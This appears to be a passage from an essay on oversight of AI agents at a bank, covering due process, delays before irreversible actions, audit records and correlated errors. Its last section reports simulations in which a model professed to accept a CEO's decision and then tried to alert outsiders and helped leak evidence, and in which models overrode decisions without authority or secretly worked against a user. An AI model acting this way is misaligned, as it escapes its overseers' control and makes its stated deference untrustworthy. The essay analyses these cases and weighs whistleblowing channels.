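The customer also can't argue against a score that nobody will explain. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses a case brought by Houston teachers, in which a federal court accepted that firing people based on a secret algorithm could violate their right to due process. In a sentencing case, another court allowed a secret risk score but required that judges be warned that the secrecy prevented an individual assessment and that nobody had validated the score for the defendant's circumstances. Judges also could not let the score determine the sentence. A human judge may be able to follow such a warning, but AI judges responded unevenly to similar ones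 in Shah and colleagues' tests. The bank would therefore do better to disclose the evidence behind the score.

### Acting in seconds and reviewing later

An agent can close an account, pay out the balance and delete the file in a few seconds, before anyone can appeal. Perez suggests requiring a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. A transfer would settle only after the delay, and a deleted file would remain recoverable until then. Perez would limit this to actions harmful enough to justify the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. Before closing an account, the bank could lock it, send the customer its reasons and wait three days before doing anything permanent.

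Whoever hears the appeal also needs a record of what happened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that an agent's record can support a legal finding about particular events only if it contains a label connecting each event to the relevant legal category, such as "protected data", and the relationship between events on which the finding depends, such as whether a message drew on a confidential file. The table adapts Janssen's four examples to the bank.

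| Question in a later dispute | What a simple log records | What the record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected customer data leave the bank? | The agent sent a file | What kind of data it held, and whether the recipient was outside the bank |
| Could an employee have stopped the closure? | The agent closed the account at 9:14 | Who had the authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did confidential information reach the wrong team? | One agent read a file, and another sent a message | Whether the message used information from the file |
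| Was the approval valid? | The agent used an approval | What it covered, and whether it had expired or someone had withdrawn it |

In the third row, the bank may have permitted both actions, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong, and sealing the log wouldn't help either.

Janssen's argument is close to true by definition, since nobody can read a fact from a log that doesn't contain it. Its practical importance depends on how often investigators lack these facts and can't work them out. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of records, but has reported no results. Janssen also accepts that a record with both features may be false or incomplete. If the agent wrongly labels a file as harmless, the record will contain the same mistake. The proposal leaves out questions about patterns, such as whether the bank treats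 foreign customers unfairly, which a single customer's file can't answer however detailed it is.

### A million actions at 95%

If a bank's agents take a million actions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the expected number of mistakes is 50,000. If the mistakes are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 49,000 and 51,000, so the bank can plan for them. But the mistakes may have a single cause. Suppose every action depends on the same monitoring model, and there is a 5% chance that a software update has broken the model and made every action wrong. Each action is still 95% likely to be right and the expected number of mistakes is still 50,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million.

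The cost formula doesn't distinguish between these situations because it applies to one action at a time. If the bank can correct 500 mistakes a day, it needs 100 days to correct 50,000 and more than five years to correct a million. A court decides far fewer cases, and different judges and juries hear them, so one fault is less likely to affect every case.

The bank can reduce the danger by limiting how many accounts its agents may lock in an hour and checking early results before letting them continue. About 50 mistakes in the first 1,000 actions would be normal, but 80 would almost certainly mean that something had gone wrong. This check works only when the bank learns of mistakes quickly, which is another reason not to let agents close accounts or report customers by themselves. A limit could also leave customers unprotected during a real wave of attacks, so an employee should be able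 to raise it after checking a sample of the alerts.

### What a count of mistakes leaves out

Courts demand strong evidence to maintain public trust as well as to reduce mistakes. In *Winship*, the Supreme Court wanted the public to be confident that courts would not condemn innocent people. A bank needs some of the same legitimacy, and customers may not trust one that closes accounts without explanation, even if its decisions are nearly always right.

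Asking for a customer's explanation is also a matter of dignity. Even if a model could predict customers' explanations so well that asking for them never changed the result, a customer could reasonably feel that the bank had treated her as a data point if it closed her account without asking for hers.

Standards of proof also affect behaviour. Kaplow argues that a threshold should depend on how much it deters harmful acts and discourages innocent ones. If the bank readily accuses customers of staging account takeovers, it may deter some fraud but also make honest victims afraid to report theft.

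The bank could try to add all this to the cost of a mistake. The effect on reporting could in principle be measured, but nobody knows what being heard is worth in dollars. Any figure would also let the agent skip the hearing whenever enough money was at stake. It is better to require certain steps before every serious action, whatever the probability: telling the customer, giving reasons, considering her answer and naming an employee who is responsible. A less serious action, such as an hour's hold, needs fewer of these steps.

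### An AI that acts on its own conclusions

An agent may also consider acting on its own conclusion, for example that a manager at the bank is stealing from customers. It would then act as witness, prosecutor and judge, roles that a court gives to different people.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Under this constitution, if not undermining human oversight appears to conflict with acting ethically, Claude should generally put oversight first. Anthropic's reason is that current models may do harm through mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of the context, not that oversight ultimately matters more than ethics. People must therefore be able to correct the models and, if necessary, stop them. This concern remains even when a model assigns a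 high probability to its conclusion, because the same flaws could make it confident in a wrong one.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, found signs that a new model had failed a safety test. It told the simulated chief executive, who reviewed the evidence and decided to go ahead. Claude said it respected his decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers and, when that failed, helped a junior employee leak the evidence. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, called this "AI out of control" even if the motive was ethical, and asked who would be accountable for a leak that nobody had told the model to arrange. Maury Shenk, who runs another AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome.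 Opus 4.5 also came out before Anthropic's new constitution in January, so the simulation doesn't test whether that document works.

Models can also misjudge when to intervene. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that all 12 models in one simulation sometimes overrode a decision without authority, usually openly. They also report that in a fraud scenario, one model helped the fraudster in some runs and secretly worked against him in others.

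Restraint has a serious drawback, however, because the people with authority over an AI may be the wrongdoers. If the manager really is stealing, an agent that defers to him protects him. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that agents must sometimes break rules to serve the rules' purpose, and that AI systems should be able to report wrongdoing by the companies that make or deploy them. Companies know far more than their users about what their systems do, and have little reason to reveal it.

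Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an agent report first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and then to a regulator, rather than send evidence to whomever it chooses. The agent could skip the first step if the matter was urgent, and the case could move up if that step failed. Someone would check that the agent had proper access to the information, that its allegation was coherent and that reliable evidence did not contradict it. Under this system, Claude could have gone to an auditor in the simulation after the chief executive overruled it, instead of recruiting an employee. The proposal is only a sketch, and Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might exploit the reporting channel and that the law hasn't settled who is liable for a false report.

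A channel of this kind answers much of the objection, provided the company authorises it in advance. A person would treat the agent's conclusion as a tip, which can start an inquiry without proving anything, and decide what to do next. The channel also protects against a thief who plants false documents to make the agent act. But it fails if the wrongdoers control every channel, and Anthropic's ordering then allows some harm that a well-informed agent could have prevented.

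Anthropic justifies the ordering by the limits of current models, so the argument for it should weaken if models prove reliable. But a model that never acts alone produces no direct record of how well it would do alone. The bank could ask its agent to write down what it would have done in each case, then compare those notes with what investigators later found.
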